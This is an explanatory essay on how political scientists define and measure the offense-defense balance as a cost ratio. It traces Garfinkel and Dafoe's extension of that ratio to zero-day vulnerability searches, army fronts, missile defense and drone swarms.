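# Glaser and Kaufmann's Cost-Ratio Definition of the Offense-Defense Balance and Its Use for AI

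## The ratio of attacker cost to defender cost

In international relations, the offense-defense balance describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given goal, form of conflict and pair of actors. Scholars have used it to explain why some periods see more war than others, and why some rivals race to arm while others do not. For a long time they used the concept loosely. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) proposed defining it as the amount an attacker would need to spend to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on the forces protecting it. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, inverted that ratio and applied it to automated hacking and drone swarms.

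### The security dilemma

People wanted such a measure because of the security dilemma, of which Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account. States have no world government to protect them, so they arm themselves, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain had no equivalent way to protect itself. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. The Germans understood this well. When they built a powerful fleet of their own before the First World War, the British believed it could only be meant for use against them.

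Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. If defense has a large enough advantage, a state can make itself much more secure while making its neighbors only slightly less secure.

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate his argument about arms races. Suppose it takes three dollars of attacking forces to beat one dollar of defending forces. If a state adds $30 billion of forces that it could use to attack, its neighbor can return to its old level of safety by spending $10 billion. If the first state then worries about that $10 billion, it needs another $3.3 billion, and the additions keep shrinking, for a total of about $45 billion. Now suppose that one dollar of attacking forces beats two dollars of defending forces. By the same logic, the additions are $30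 billion, $60 billion, $120 billion, and so on without limit.

The danger of war rises when attacking beats waiting, because each government in a crisis then has a reason to move first and knows that the other does too. Jervis interprets the summer of 1914 this way. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most of Europe's leaders expected the next war to be similar. So they kept military budgets high, formed alliances in advance, and believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other side's mobilization. But in the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, later expanded the theory into ten ways that easy conquest leads to war, including greater secrecy, harder bargaining and more frequent faits accomplis. He argues that a mistaken belief in easy conquest has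 all ten effects too.

Not everyone accepts the prediction. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argues that a strong offense makes war a gamble between total victory and total defeat, which should make rulers who want to stay in power more cautious. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and find that the states' welfare follows a U-shape as offensive advantage grows. Welfare is highest when defense is very strong, because deterrence then requires few arms. It is lowest at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where peace requires heavy armament and wars are long and destructive, and it recovers somewhat when offense is so strong that wars end quickly.

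Van Evera concedes that Fearon's deduction seems sound, but replies that very few policymakers in history have treated a strong offense as a reason for caution. In presenting their own result, Bressler and colleagues warn that governments have often overrated offense, and that several invasions expected to be swift, such as Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980, became years of attrition.

Fearon and Van Evera disagree partly because they define "balance" differently. Both look at Europe in the century after Napoleon, when major wars were rare. Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of the balance, so Britain's readiness to side against an aggressor makes the period more defensive, and the theory predicts peace. Fearon leaves diplomacy out and looks at how the wars went. Wars between 1648 and 1789 tended to drag on for years without a decision, which suggests strong defense, while those between 1815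 and 1914 were fewer and shorter, with decisive battles, which suggests strong offense. On that reading, the more offensive period was also the more peaceful one. Better data on nineteenth-century wars would not settle the disagreement unless the two first agreed on a definition.

### Rival definitions

There were plenty to choose from. Glaser and Kaufmann reviewed definitions based on:

- The ease of conquest. Jervis's plainest statement is of this kind: offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own.
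- Outspending. How much must one side spend on offense to offset what the other spends on defense? Jervis asks this too, about a single dollar.
- The value of territory, or what a state can expect from attacking it compared with defending it. Fearon writes this as the difference between two expected utilities. Any technology or feature of geography that increases the utility of attacking relative to defending tips the balance toward offense.
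- The incentive to strike first. Given the forces that both sides already have, is it better to attack or to wait?
- Territory changing hands, with frequent or large changes taken as a sign that offense is strong.
- The traits of weapons. Mobile weapons count as offensive on this view, and fortifications as defensive. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons on this basis, without success.

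These tests can give opposite answers about the same war. In the late summer of 1914, the German army overran most of Belgium and a belt of northern France. The amount of land that changed hands suggests that offense was strong. Britain and France then spent most of the next four years trying to push the Germans out, with terrible losses, because soldiers in trenches were so hard to dislodge. Defense therefore had the advantage by the outspending test. Jervis uses the case to argue that if an army can put up good defenses quickly, strong defense also helps an aggressor keep the land it has seized.

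### What the attacker needs to spend

Glaser and Kaufmann's own definition is a stricter version of the outspending test. They define the balance as the amount an attacker must invest in the forces needed to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has invested in its forces. If a defender has spent 10 billion dollars and an attacker would need to spend 30 billion to take its land, the balance is 3. A higher ratio favors defense because the attacker must spend more for each dollar the defender spends.

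X is what the defender has actually spent on its forces. Y is what the attacker would need to spend, a hypothetical amount that appears in no government's budget. In the example, the balance is 3 whether the attacker spends 60 billion, which is more than it needs, or attacks after spending only 15 billion, in which case it will probably lose. So if attackers in some period spent twice as much as defenders, that would be evidence of what governments could afford or thought prudent, but only weak evidence about the balance.

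A thought experiment in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) helps illustrate Y, although Lynn-Jones proposed it for a closely related definition that deals only with technology. An army training center gives a defending commander a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons at current prices, and the task of holding a position. The attacking commander also gets a budget and can buy the same troops and weapons at the same prices. They repeat the exercise, with a larger attacking budget each time, until the attacker wins a chosen share of the time, perhaps 70 or 90 percent. The attacker's budget at that point is the Y for that defender. Lynn-Jones notes that "defense-offense balance" would be a more precise name for the result, since a high number indicates strong defense.

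A ratio of 1 is also an awkward dividing line between offensive and defensive eras. Van Evera observes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and when he calls a period "offense dominant" he means only that offense was easier than usual. If he is right, the interesting changes mostly happen above 1. A fall from 3 to 1.5 matters a great deal even though the attacker still has to outspend the defender.

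### Balance, power and skill

Glaser and Kaufmann chose a ratio because it links the resources a state has to what its forces can do. Theorists in the realist tradition, which includes this work, had long explained the behavior of states by the distribution of power, or roughly who has more wealth, people and industry. But a state's wealth threatens its neighbors only to the extent that the state can turn it into forces able to conquer them. Lynn-Jones describes the balance as the ease of that conversion. The ratio measures this ease in terms of cost, which can be calculated for trenches as well as tanks.

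The price can then go into a simple quotient:

attacker's prospects = (attacker's resources ÷ defender's resources) ÷ (Y/X)

If an attacker is twice as rich as its target and both put the same share of their wealth into the contest, the attacker can spend 2 dollars for each dollar the defender spends. With a balance of 3, it needs to spend 3 dollars, so the attack fails. The quotient of what it can spend and what it needs to spend is 2/3. If a new siege weapon lowers the balance to 1.5, the quotient rises to 4/3, and the same attacker can take the territory with money left over. The outcome changes when the balance equals the attacker's advantage in resources, which here is 2.

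Power and the balance are easy to confuse because different combinations of the two can give the same quotient. An attacker four times as rich as its target, facing a balance of 3, also gets 4/3. A historian who knows only that the conquest succeeded cannot tell whether offense had become easier or the conqueror was very rich. Fearon complains that scholars often confuse the two, and he blames the phrase "offensive advantage", which can mean either.

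Van Evera uses nearly the same numbers, for forces instead of money, to show how the balance affects the temptation to strike first. In his example, a surprise attack turns a 1-to-2 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. If attackers need 3 to 1 to conquer, neither side can conquer the other before or after the strike, so the surprise gains little. If they need only 1.5 to 1, the side that strikes could have been conquered before the attack but can now conquer its rival. The cost ratio is therefore distinct from the incentive to strike first, but a low ratio increases that incentive.

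Military skill must also be excluded from the balance, as Fearon's discussion of tanks shows. Tanks are usually said to have favored offense in the 1930s, though hardly anyone outside Germany realized it. Yet most analysts who studied the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, where both sides had many tanks and knew how to use them, thought defense had the advantage, even leaving nuclear weapons aside. If defense would also have had the advantage in 1940 had all the armies been well prepared, then tanks as a technology did not favor offense. Germany had learned to use them before its neighbors did, a lead that Fearon counts as part of the balance of power. Glaser and Kaufmann treat such differences as skill and exclude them from the ratio by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. Under their definition, an attacker that wins with a quotient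 of 2/3 has probably fought better than the defender, and its victory is not evidence that the balance was below 2.

Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged the new work on offense and defense in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal the following winter. Lynn-Jones reports that these letters criticized the cost ratio for ignoring how the two sides' actions in war affect each other, and for failing to separate the balance from power and skill. The criticism about power has some merit. A large country can retreat across its own territory while it gathers reserves, which raises the attacker's costs, and its size is usually also part of what makes it powerful. In such a case, size affects both sides of the ratio, so dividing one by the other does not fully separate the balance from power.

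Glaser and Kaufmann call their definition preferable but don't claim it is the only workable one, and they expected it to prompt a new round of criticism. Lynn-Jones thinks scholars should stop looking for a single offense-defense balance. He distinguishes four approaches, which differ on whether the balance applies to a whole era or a particular pair of states and whether it includes skill. He argues that each approach amounts to a separate theory.

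## The assumptions that give the ratio a definite value

Y, the amount an attacker would need to spend, depends on what the attacker wants, what losses it will accept and how well each side fights. Glaser and Kaufmann settle these matters with six specifications. Without them, two analysts could study the same armies and report different ratios.

### What counts as a successful attack

The ratio includes what the attacker spends on its forces but not the soldiers and equipment it loses in combat. An attacker can often reduce those losses by spending more. Suppose a defender has spent $10 billion. An army costing $20 billion could conquer it but would lose 200,000 soldiers, while an army costing $30 billion, with more aircraft and artillery, would lose only 50,000. The balance is 2 if the attacker will accept the heavier losses and 3 if it won't. Glaser and Kaufmann therefore assume a fixed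 level of losses that the attacker finds acceptable.

Nuclear weapons show why this limit matters. Most offense-defense theorists think they gave defenders a huge advantage because, as Lynn-Jones explains, a state that conquers a country with a nuclear deterrent is likely to be destroyed itself. Without a limit on losses, the ratio would not reflect that advantage, since the invading army might still reach the capital quite cheaply. The limit means that the attacker must also prevent retaliation, and if no amount of spending can do that, Y has no finite value.

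The analyst also has to say how much territory the attacker wants. In October 1973 Egypt sent its army across the Suez Canal to seize a strip of the east bank where its air-defense missiles could protect the troops. Retaking the whole Sinai Peninsula would have required a larger and more mobile army. So the balance between Egypt and Israel had at least two values that month, a lower one for the strip and a higher one for the peninsula.

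Success also has to mean winning the war, because an attacker can win battles and still fail. On March 21, 1918, the German army broke through the British lines near the Somme and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. By November Germany had lost the war. An analyst who judged success by the battle would conclude that offense had become easy, while one who judged it by the war would conclude that Germany had needed far more than it had. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) reports an objection from critics who prefer to study single operations, that a government is unlikely to start a war if it expects its first operation to fail. That is true, but a government that expects to win the first operation and lose the war also has a good reason not to start one.

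### The best attack against the best defense

Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can. Without this optimality assumption, the ratio would change whenever a general made a mistake.

Glaser and Kaufmann's example is blitzkrieg, the use of fast armored forces with air support to break through a front and collapse the defense behind it. Tanks, aircraft and radios helped attackers much less than Germany's defeat of Poland in five weeks and France in six suggests. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that 1943–45 is a better guide than 1939–40 to how this technology affected the balance, because by then Germany's enemies had also learned how to use it and how to stop it. In July 1943 a German armored offensive failed against deep Soviet defenses at Kursk, and the Allied offensives that succeeded later mostly had large advantages in troops and equipment.

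Stephen Biddle, who studies military operations, gives skill a much larger role. In his theory, as Lynn-Jones describes it, a modern attack succeeds when the attacker masses forces at one point while keeping them concealed and dispersed, suppresses the defenders' fire and exploits a breakthrough quickly. Success is also more likely if the defender has deployed too shallowly or kept no mobile reserve. Biddle thinks these practices matter more than technology or the size of the armies. If he is right, the optimality assumption excludes most of what decides battles. The ratio could still be correct, but it would often be a poor forecast of who wins.

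Blagden objects more fundamentally that technology and skill can't be separated at all. He defines technology as people's knowledge of how to get more out of their labor, and treats a microchip or a steam engine as a visible product of that knowledge. Using any weapon takes some proficiency, so he considers it neat but meaningless to assess the weapon without the people who use it.

Blagden's objection goes too far, because one can give two equally trained commanders the same catalog of weapons and ask how much more the attacker must spend, as in Lynn-Jones's training-center experiment. But the answer depends on how much the commanders know. In the spring of 1940, nobody had shown how to stop massed armor. If "best" means the best anyone knew at the time, then offense was easier in 1940 than in 1943, with broadly similar weapons. If it means the best anyone later discovered, the balance changed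 much less, but no government in 1940 could have calculated it. Using 1943–45 as evidence about the earlier campaigns implies the second meaning. This part of Blagden's objection still holds, and it matters most when a weapon is new.

Assuming that both sides use optimal strategies does help answer an objection that Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard raised in the exchange with Davis and colleagues, that the ratio ignores how each side's actions affect the other's. A deep defense is excellent against one kind of attack and wasteful against another, so a strategy's cost depends on what the opponent does. But if each side uses its best strategy against the other's best strategy, Y already includes the effects of this interaction. In practice, both strategies are hard to work out, and armies have often discovered them only by fighting a war.

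### Pairs of states and the compound balance

Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance between a particular pair of states, not for a whole international system. Blagden observes that the German army overran France with relative ease but could not do the same across the English Channel. No single number for Europe in 1940 would describe both cases, and an average would not be accurate for either.

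Each pair also has two "directional" balances, depending on who attacks. Country A may have mountains on its side of the border and open plains on the other, so that A can attack much more cheaply than B. Glaser and Kaufmann multiply the two directional balances to get the compound balance, which describes the relationship as a whole. In one of their cases, the directional balances are 1/2 and 6, for a product of 3. In the other, both are 3, for a product of 9.

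A little algebra explains why they multiply. Let *a* and *b* be what A and B spend on forces that can both attack and defend. Let R_A be the balance when A attacks and R_B the balance when B attacks, and assume that neither changes as budgets grow. B is safe if *a* is less than R_A × *b*, and A is safe if *b* is less than R_B × *a*. Both are safe when

*a* ÷ R_A < *b* < R_B × *a*

Some value of *b* satisfies this only if R_A × R_B is greater than 1.

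Suppose the balances are 1/2 and 6, and A spends $10 billion. B is safe only if it spends more than $20 billion, because A needs 50 cents to beat each of B's dollars. A is safe as long as B spends less than $60 billion. Both countries are therefore safe if B spends between $20 billion and $60 billion, a threefold range. When both balances are 3, B's budget can be anywhere from about $3.3 billion to $30 billion, a ninefold range. The product of the two balances determines whether both countries can be secure at the same time, and how much room they have for error. If the balances were 1/2 and 1.5, with a product of 3/4, B would need to spend more than $20 billion to be safe, but A would be safe only if B spent less than $15 billion, so at least one of them would always be in danger.

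The product of the two balances also determines how an arms race develops. In the earlier race, both balances were 3, and each of A's additions was a ninth of the one before, so an initial $30 billion led to a total of about $45 billion. If the balances are instead 1/2 and 6, B has to add $60 billion in reply to A's first $30 billion, and A then adds another $10 billion, a third of its first addition. This race also dies out, but the total is $135 billion.

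A product above 1 does not guarantee that both countries can afford to be safe. In the lopsided case, B has to spend at least twice as much as A. If B is the poorer country, it may be unable to spend that much and so remain unsafe, even though the compound balance favors defense.

### What to include in the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann take what they call a broad approach, which includes anything that systematically changes the cost of taking territory from a given defender. They count technology, geography and the size of the forces, since large armies can cover a frontier that small ones would leave full of gaps. They also count nationalism, because people who identify strongly with their country tend to fight harder for it and to resist occupation, so the invader needs more troops.

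Their last factor is how much an attacker can use captured resources, such as fuel and railways, to continue the same war. Lynn-Jones distinguishes this from the wealth a conqueror collects after winning. A rich province may be a tempting target because of what it will yield over the next 20 years, but those profits don't reduce the cost of the army needed to take it.

Unlike Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann exclude the behavior of allies from the balance. When a third country joins the defender, the attacker faces more forces, but it may still need to spend the same amount to beat each dollar of defending forces. Including alliances would also risk circularity, because offense-defense theorists want to use the balance to explain alliances, for instance by predicting that states will form them faster and more tightly when conquest is easy.

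Glaser and Kaufmann also exclude first-move advantages, because the incentive to strike first is distinct from the cost of taking territory. A surprise raid that destroys aircraft on the ground can benefit a country that only wants to protect itself as much as it can benefit an aggressor.

Jack Levy in the 1980s and Lynn-Jones in the 1990s favored a narrower approach that counts only military technology. New weapons tend to spread quickly among the major powers, so a balance based on technology could have one value for the whole international system at any given time. Theorists could then use that value to explain general patterns, such as how often wars occur and whether the world has a few large states or many small ones. Including geography would prevent this, because geography differs for each pair of states. Supporters of the narrow approach also worry that a long list of factors makes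 the theory impossible to refute, because some factor will fit any outcome. Richard Betts, reviewing Van Evera's broader version, called it a "gross megavariable".

The broad approach is better for estimating what an attack would cost. Blagden points out that American technology was less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than it presumably would have been in Central Europe, and that thermal cameras might have made the same jungles less of an obstacle. Because a technology's effect depends on where an army uses it, a value for technology alone isn't enough to estimate what a particular attacker needs. Lynn-Jones himself came to doubt that the narrow balance explains much unless it is extreme. He found even the nuclear evidence mixed, since the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly but also ran a vigorous arms race that should have been unnecessary if defense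 was so strong.

The broad approach is hard to apply to a whole international system. Lynn-Jones thinks Glaser and Kaufmann's version may explain arms races and deterrence between two particular countries but explains little about alliances or the frequency of war across the system. Glaser and Kaufmann accept that predictions for a whole system require some factor, such as nuclear weapons, to be extreme for every pair of countries.

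### Measuring the ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann argue that analysts can measure the balance wherever net assessment works, despite critics' long-standing complaint that nobody can measure it. Military planners routinely use net assessment to analyze how well one country's forces could carry out a mission against another's. Usually the analyst starts with the forces both sides have and predicts whether an attack would succeed. To find the ratio, the analyst holds the defender's forces fixed, enlarges the attacker's until the attack succeeds, and compares the costs of the two forces.

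One of Glaser and Kaufmann's examples is Posen's *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984), which estimated that the Warsaw Pact had an advantage of about 1.2 to 1 in forces and that NATO had a good chance of stopping an attack. If so, the offense-defense balance was above 1.2. To find out how far above, Posen would have had to repeat the analysis with larger and larger Pact armies until NATO's defense failed. Also, 1.2 is a ratio of forces, and it is a ratio of costs only if equivalent forces cost the two alliances about the same.

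Colin Gray, a strategist, objects that war is too unpredictable for such calculations. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that governments have to make them anyway, since they can't decide what forces to buy without some idea of what those forces could do. But having to make a forecast doesn't make it accurate. *The Russia-Ukraine war* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that experts' judgments of Russian and Ukrainian military capacity before the 2022 invasion were "wildly at variance with reality", even though leading experts had been remarkably certain of them.

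Some of that error may have concerned skill, which the ratio excludes, so an analyst calculating the ratio would not have had to predict how badly Russia would use its army. But excluding skill also means that the analyst could not check the ratio against the war's outcome without first estimating how much of that outcome was due to skill. Gray's objection therefore still applies to precise estimates. Analysts can probably use net assessment to distinguish a balance of 1 from a balance of 10, but the Ukrainian case gives little reason to trust it to distinguish 2 from 3.

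Biddle prefers to measure more concrete quantities, such as how many casualties attackers suffer for each defender casualty or for each unit of territory they take. These numbers are easier to find after a war, but they do not separate the two sides' skill from other factors. Lynn-Jones compares measuring the balance of technology to measuring inflation. The American consumer price index tracks a basket of goods that most people do not buy regularly, and it accounts poorly for changes in quality, but it still shows trends. Repeated estimates of Y/X under the same assumptions could also show trends, even if nobody trusted the level.

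Jonathan Shimshoni objects that armies look for ingenious ways to turn any technology to their own advantage, so the technology does not settle which side it helps. The optimality assumption answers much of this objection by allowing both sides to be equally ingenious. If the defender can copy or counter a new idea, the attacker has only a temporary lead in skill. If no counter exists, conquest has become cheaper and the ratio should fall. It may take years to learn which is true, as it did with blitzkrieg.

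John Mearsheimer argues that most weapons can be used for both offense and defense. Tanks, for example, can lead an invasion or a counterattack against one. This was a serious problem for the diplomats who tried to ban offensive weapons in 1932, but the cost ratio does not require anyone to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. The analyst lets both sides buy tanks and asks whether the attacker now needs more or less money than before. Lynn-Jones adds that Mearsheimer's own method is not very different, since he judges whether a country can carry out a successful blitzkrieg by examining force size, geography and technology. The objection fails against the measure, but it still counts against the hope that a peaceful state could prove its intentions by buying only defensive forces. Blagden notes that this is impossible if those forces look the same as offensive ones, however accurately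 anyone measures the balance.

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested offense-defense theory against railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. Theorists had generally held that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber replies that defenders also need mobility, to reinforce threatened points and counterattack, and that attackers need firepower to break through before reinforcements arrive. This is a good reason not to guess which side a change favors from the type of weapon, but it does not show that the effects cancel out, and Lieber accepts that technology can occasionally favor one side.

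His more damaging claim is that perceptions of the technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. In Blagden's summary of his historical cases, Prussia in the 1860s and Germany in 1914 and 1939 attacked to improve their position against rivals, and used whatever technology they had. If this is right, a government could know the ratio exactly and still be bad at predicting wars. Glaser and Kaufmann's reply to Davis and colleagues defended their theory as structural, meaning that it explains states' behavior by the constraints they face, not by their individual character. Blagden gives the balance a smaller role. He thinks the motives for war come from elsewhere, but that a government with such motives still has to decide whether an attack would achieve its goals at an acceptable cost. That decision depends partly on the ratio, the attacker's wealth and skill, and any mistaken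 beliefs its leaders hold about these three things.

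## Garfinkel and Dafoe's version, in which the ratio changes with spending

In a 1995 article, Lynn-Jones gave the example of an attacker that must spend $3 million to beat a defender that has spent $1 million, and called this a balance of 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes the same ratio at every level of spending. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. The usual calculations about arms races also depend on this assumption.

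Glaser and Kaufmann's wording avoids it by tying the ratio to the forces the defender has deployed, so a larger deployment can have a different ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe that this makes the balance a function of what the defender spends, not a constant. Glaser and Kaufmann do not highlight this point, though they anticipated part of it in 1998 when they briefly discussed how many troops an army has for each stretch of front.

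Garfinkel and Dafoe also object that both definitions treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. That suits the capture of a capital better than a cyberattack on a power grid, which might black out a region, a few towns or nothing. The objection applies better to Lynn-Jones's 1995 example than to his 2001 training-center exercise, which already allowed for an attacker that wins only some of the time. In a footnote, Lynn-Jones also suggested running the exercise with brigades and then with divisions, to see whether the balance varied with the size of the forces. If it did, analysts could report several balances, as economists report several measures of the money supply, or average them, though an average would hide the effect that Garfinkel and Dafoe set out to study.

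### Two measures from one function

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Economists use such functions to study competition and conflict, where success usually means that one side wins. Here success can also be an amount, such as the area of land captured or its economic value. Investment can be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as the number of armored divisions, or in the utility each side gives up. Dollars are easier to measure than utility, but utility is often what matters to a government's decisions.

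A common function in economics gives the attacker's chance of winning as A ÷ (A + D). Doubling both investments leaves that chance unchanged, so using this function means assuming that only the ratio of spending matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the form of F open and derive two measures from it.

Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to expect a chosen level of success, S*:

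R(D) = D ÷ (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

The 1998 definition corresponds to the case where success is 1 if the attacker takes the territory and 0 if it doesn't, and S* is 1. The smallest sufficient A is then Glaser and Kaufmann's Y, and D is their X, so the ratio-for-success is X/Y. Garfinkel and Dafoe inverted the original ratio so that a higher number would mean easier attack, so a balance of 3 under the 1998 definition becomes 1/3.

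Success-from-a-ratio instead fixes the ratio of the two investments and gives the attacker's expected success. If the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker, the measure is F(D/R*, D). Van Evera had suggested a similar measure for conquest, the probability that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources. This corresponds to an R* of about 1.

Both measures depend on D, so either can change as budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it offensive scaling when a measure rises with D and defensive scaling when it falls. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, the measure rises when investment is low enough and falls when investment is high enough.

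### Searching for the same vulnerabilities

Their main cyber example is a search for zero days, software vulnerabilities that the developers and users don't know about. The attacker is anyone trying to acquire zero days for a particular system, and everyone with an interest in patching that system counts as one defender. Both search the same software, which contains N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average until none are left.

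The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) vulnerabilities, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender misses N − min(N, D). If the two sides' discoveries are independent, each vulnerability the attacker finds has a chance of (N − min(N, D))/N of being one the defender missed. Multiplying gives the number of zero days the attacker can expect:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

For ten vulnerabilities, the results are:

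| Defender's effort | Zero days the attacker expects with equal effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero day | Y/X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | No finite value |

At low levels of spending, the attacker and defender rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so when both search harder, the attacker finds more that the defender has missed. That number starts to fall once the defender can find half of the vulnerabilities, and few are left for the attacker once the defender has found most of them.

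More defensive effort never helps the attacker in this model. The effort the attacker needs for one zero day rises with each row of the table. But when the defender increases its effort 2.5 times, from 2 to 5, the attacker needs only 1.6 times as much as before, so Y/X falls. The attacker then needs less effort to offset each unit of defense, but a defender that responded by searching less would still make itself easier to attack.

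Real software may be a long way from the turning point. If a program has 10,000 vulnerabilities and each side finds 300, the attacker expects 291 zero days. If both sides double their efforts, the attacker expects 564. Eric Rescorla defended a similar view in 2005, arguing that attackers are unlikely to have found the same vulnerabilities as defenders, so defensive searching hardly reduces the attackers' supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this view only when each side finds a small share of the vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a later essay on AI and software bugs, describes the change from low to high coverage as a move from sparse to dense sampling.

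The balance also depends on how many zero days the attacker needs. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four in Windows. In the example with ten vulnerabilities, if the defender's effort is 5, an attacker that needs four zero days must put in an effort of 8. Y/X is then 1.6, compared with 0.4 for an attacker that needs one. Once the defender's effort passes 6, the attacker's expected number of zero days stays below four however much it searches.

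An expected number can also make the defender look safer than it is. Suppose each side finds exactly eight of the ten vulnerabilities, at random. The attacker then expects 1.6 zero days, down from the peak of 2.5, but it still gets at least one in 44 of 45 cases. If the attacker needs only one, its chances barely fall until the defender has found nearly all the vulnerabilities.

### Armies on a front

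The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, where success is the size of the force that gets through the defender's line. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the front. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the maximum useful density, beyond which troops get in each other's way and are easy targets for artillery. Neither side could do better by changing only its own deployment, so the model keeps the optimality assumption.

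In their illustration, the front has ten points, each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads its force evenly, with a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole army to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, only 0.8 get through. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker would need more than one unit at a point to break through.

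To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 units against a defender with 1, 1.8 against a defender with 2, and 5 against a defender with 4. Y/X is therefore 1.4, 0.9, and 1.25, even though the local requirement is always 2 to 1. So the old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs a 3-to-1 advantage at the point of attack does not imply a balance of 3. Surprise lets the attacker reach that ratio locally with a much smaller overall advantage, or none.

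The model also implies that arms reductions can make attack easier. Two such armies that could not break through with five units each could do so if both shrank to three. Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid conclusions about war and arms races, because scholars still disagree about how the balance affects either. But they suggest that offense-defense theory may need substantial revision, since theorists have mostly treated the balance as a constant property of an era and its technology.

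The military idea is older than their model. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops per mile to cover a front without gaps. In 1991, Biddle and colleagues built a much more complex model, with several dozen parameters, that also predicts that larger forces first help the attacker capture territory and then hinder the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical evidence is weaker because it rests on guesses, though reasonable ones, about how battles would have gone with different force sizes. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. They think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. They may be right, but Glaser and Kaufmann attribute much of the same defeat to Germany's lead in using tanks, and one campaign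 isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model better, because Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites. Germany could have held each site more comfortably if both sides had had far more troops, and if both had had far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve their objectives inland.

### When to expect OD-scaling

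Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize the two models by treating a target as a set of points that both sides can cover, such as stretches of a front or vulnerabilities in a program. They give four conditions that are together sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has covered a point as fully as it can, the attacker achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point this fully.
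- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender and succeed there.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at one point, and almost nothing if it succeeds at none.

With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. As both sides invest more, the attacker can exploit gaps that appear, but these gaps close at saturation. The conditions imply that the attacker's prospects rise and later fall, but not how much investment it takes to reach the peak.

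Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides fire ten times as many missiles and interceptors, D/A stays the same and the number of hits rises tenfold. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.8, 10 missiles against 20 interceptors score 2 hits on average, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors score 20. The ratio of missiles to interceptors needed to expect 2 hits falls by at least half, because 50 missiles against 200 interceptors are enough to expect 2.5.

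The formula would stop applying if the ship could launch enough interceptors to block every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could do this, since the interceptors would interfere with one another and a ship can store and launch only a limited number. They conclude that missile defense is likely to scale offensively at all levels of spending.

Defensive drones also destroy attackers one at a time, but they can hover in a fixed area, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn, so it is easier to imagine them filling the air around what they are defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore forecast that growing swarms will help attackers at first and may later help defenders, a reversal they call plausible but far from certain. They were drawing on Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, who had imagined millions of cheap drones attacking an aircraft carrier group, and Paul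 Scharre, who had suggested that swarms of billions might become possible. At the time, no military swarm known to be in development was designed to carry munitions.

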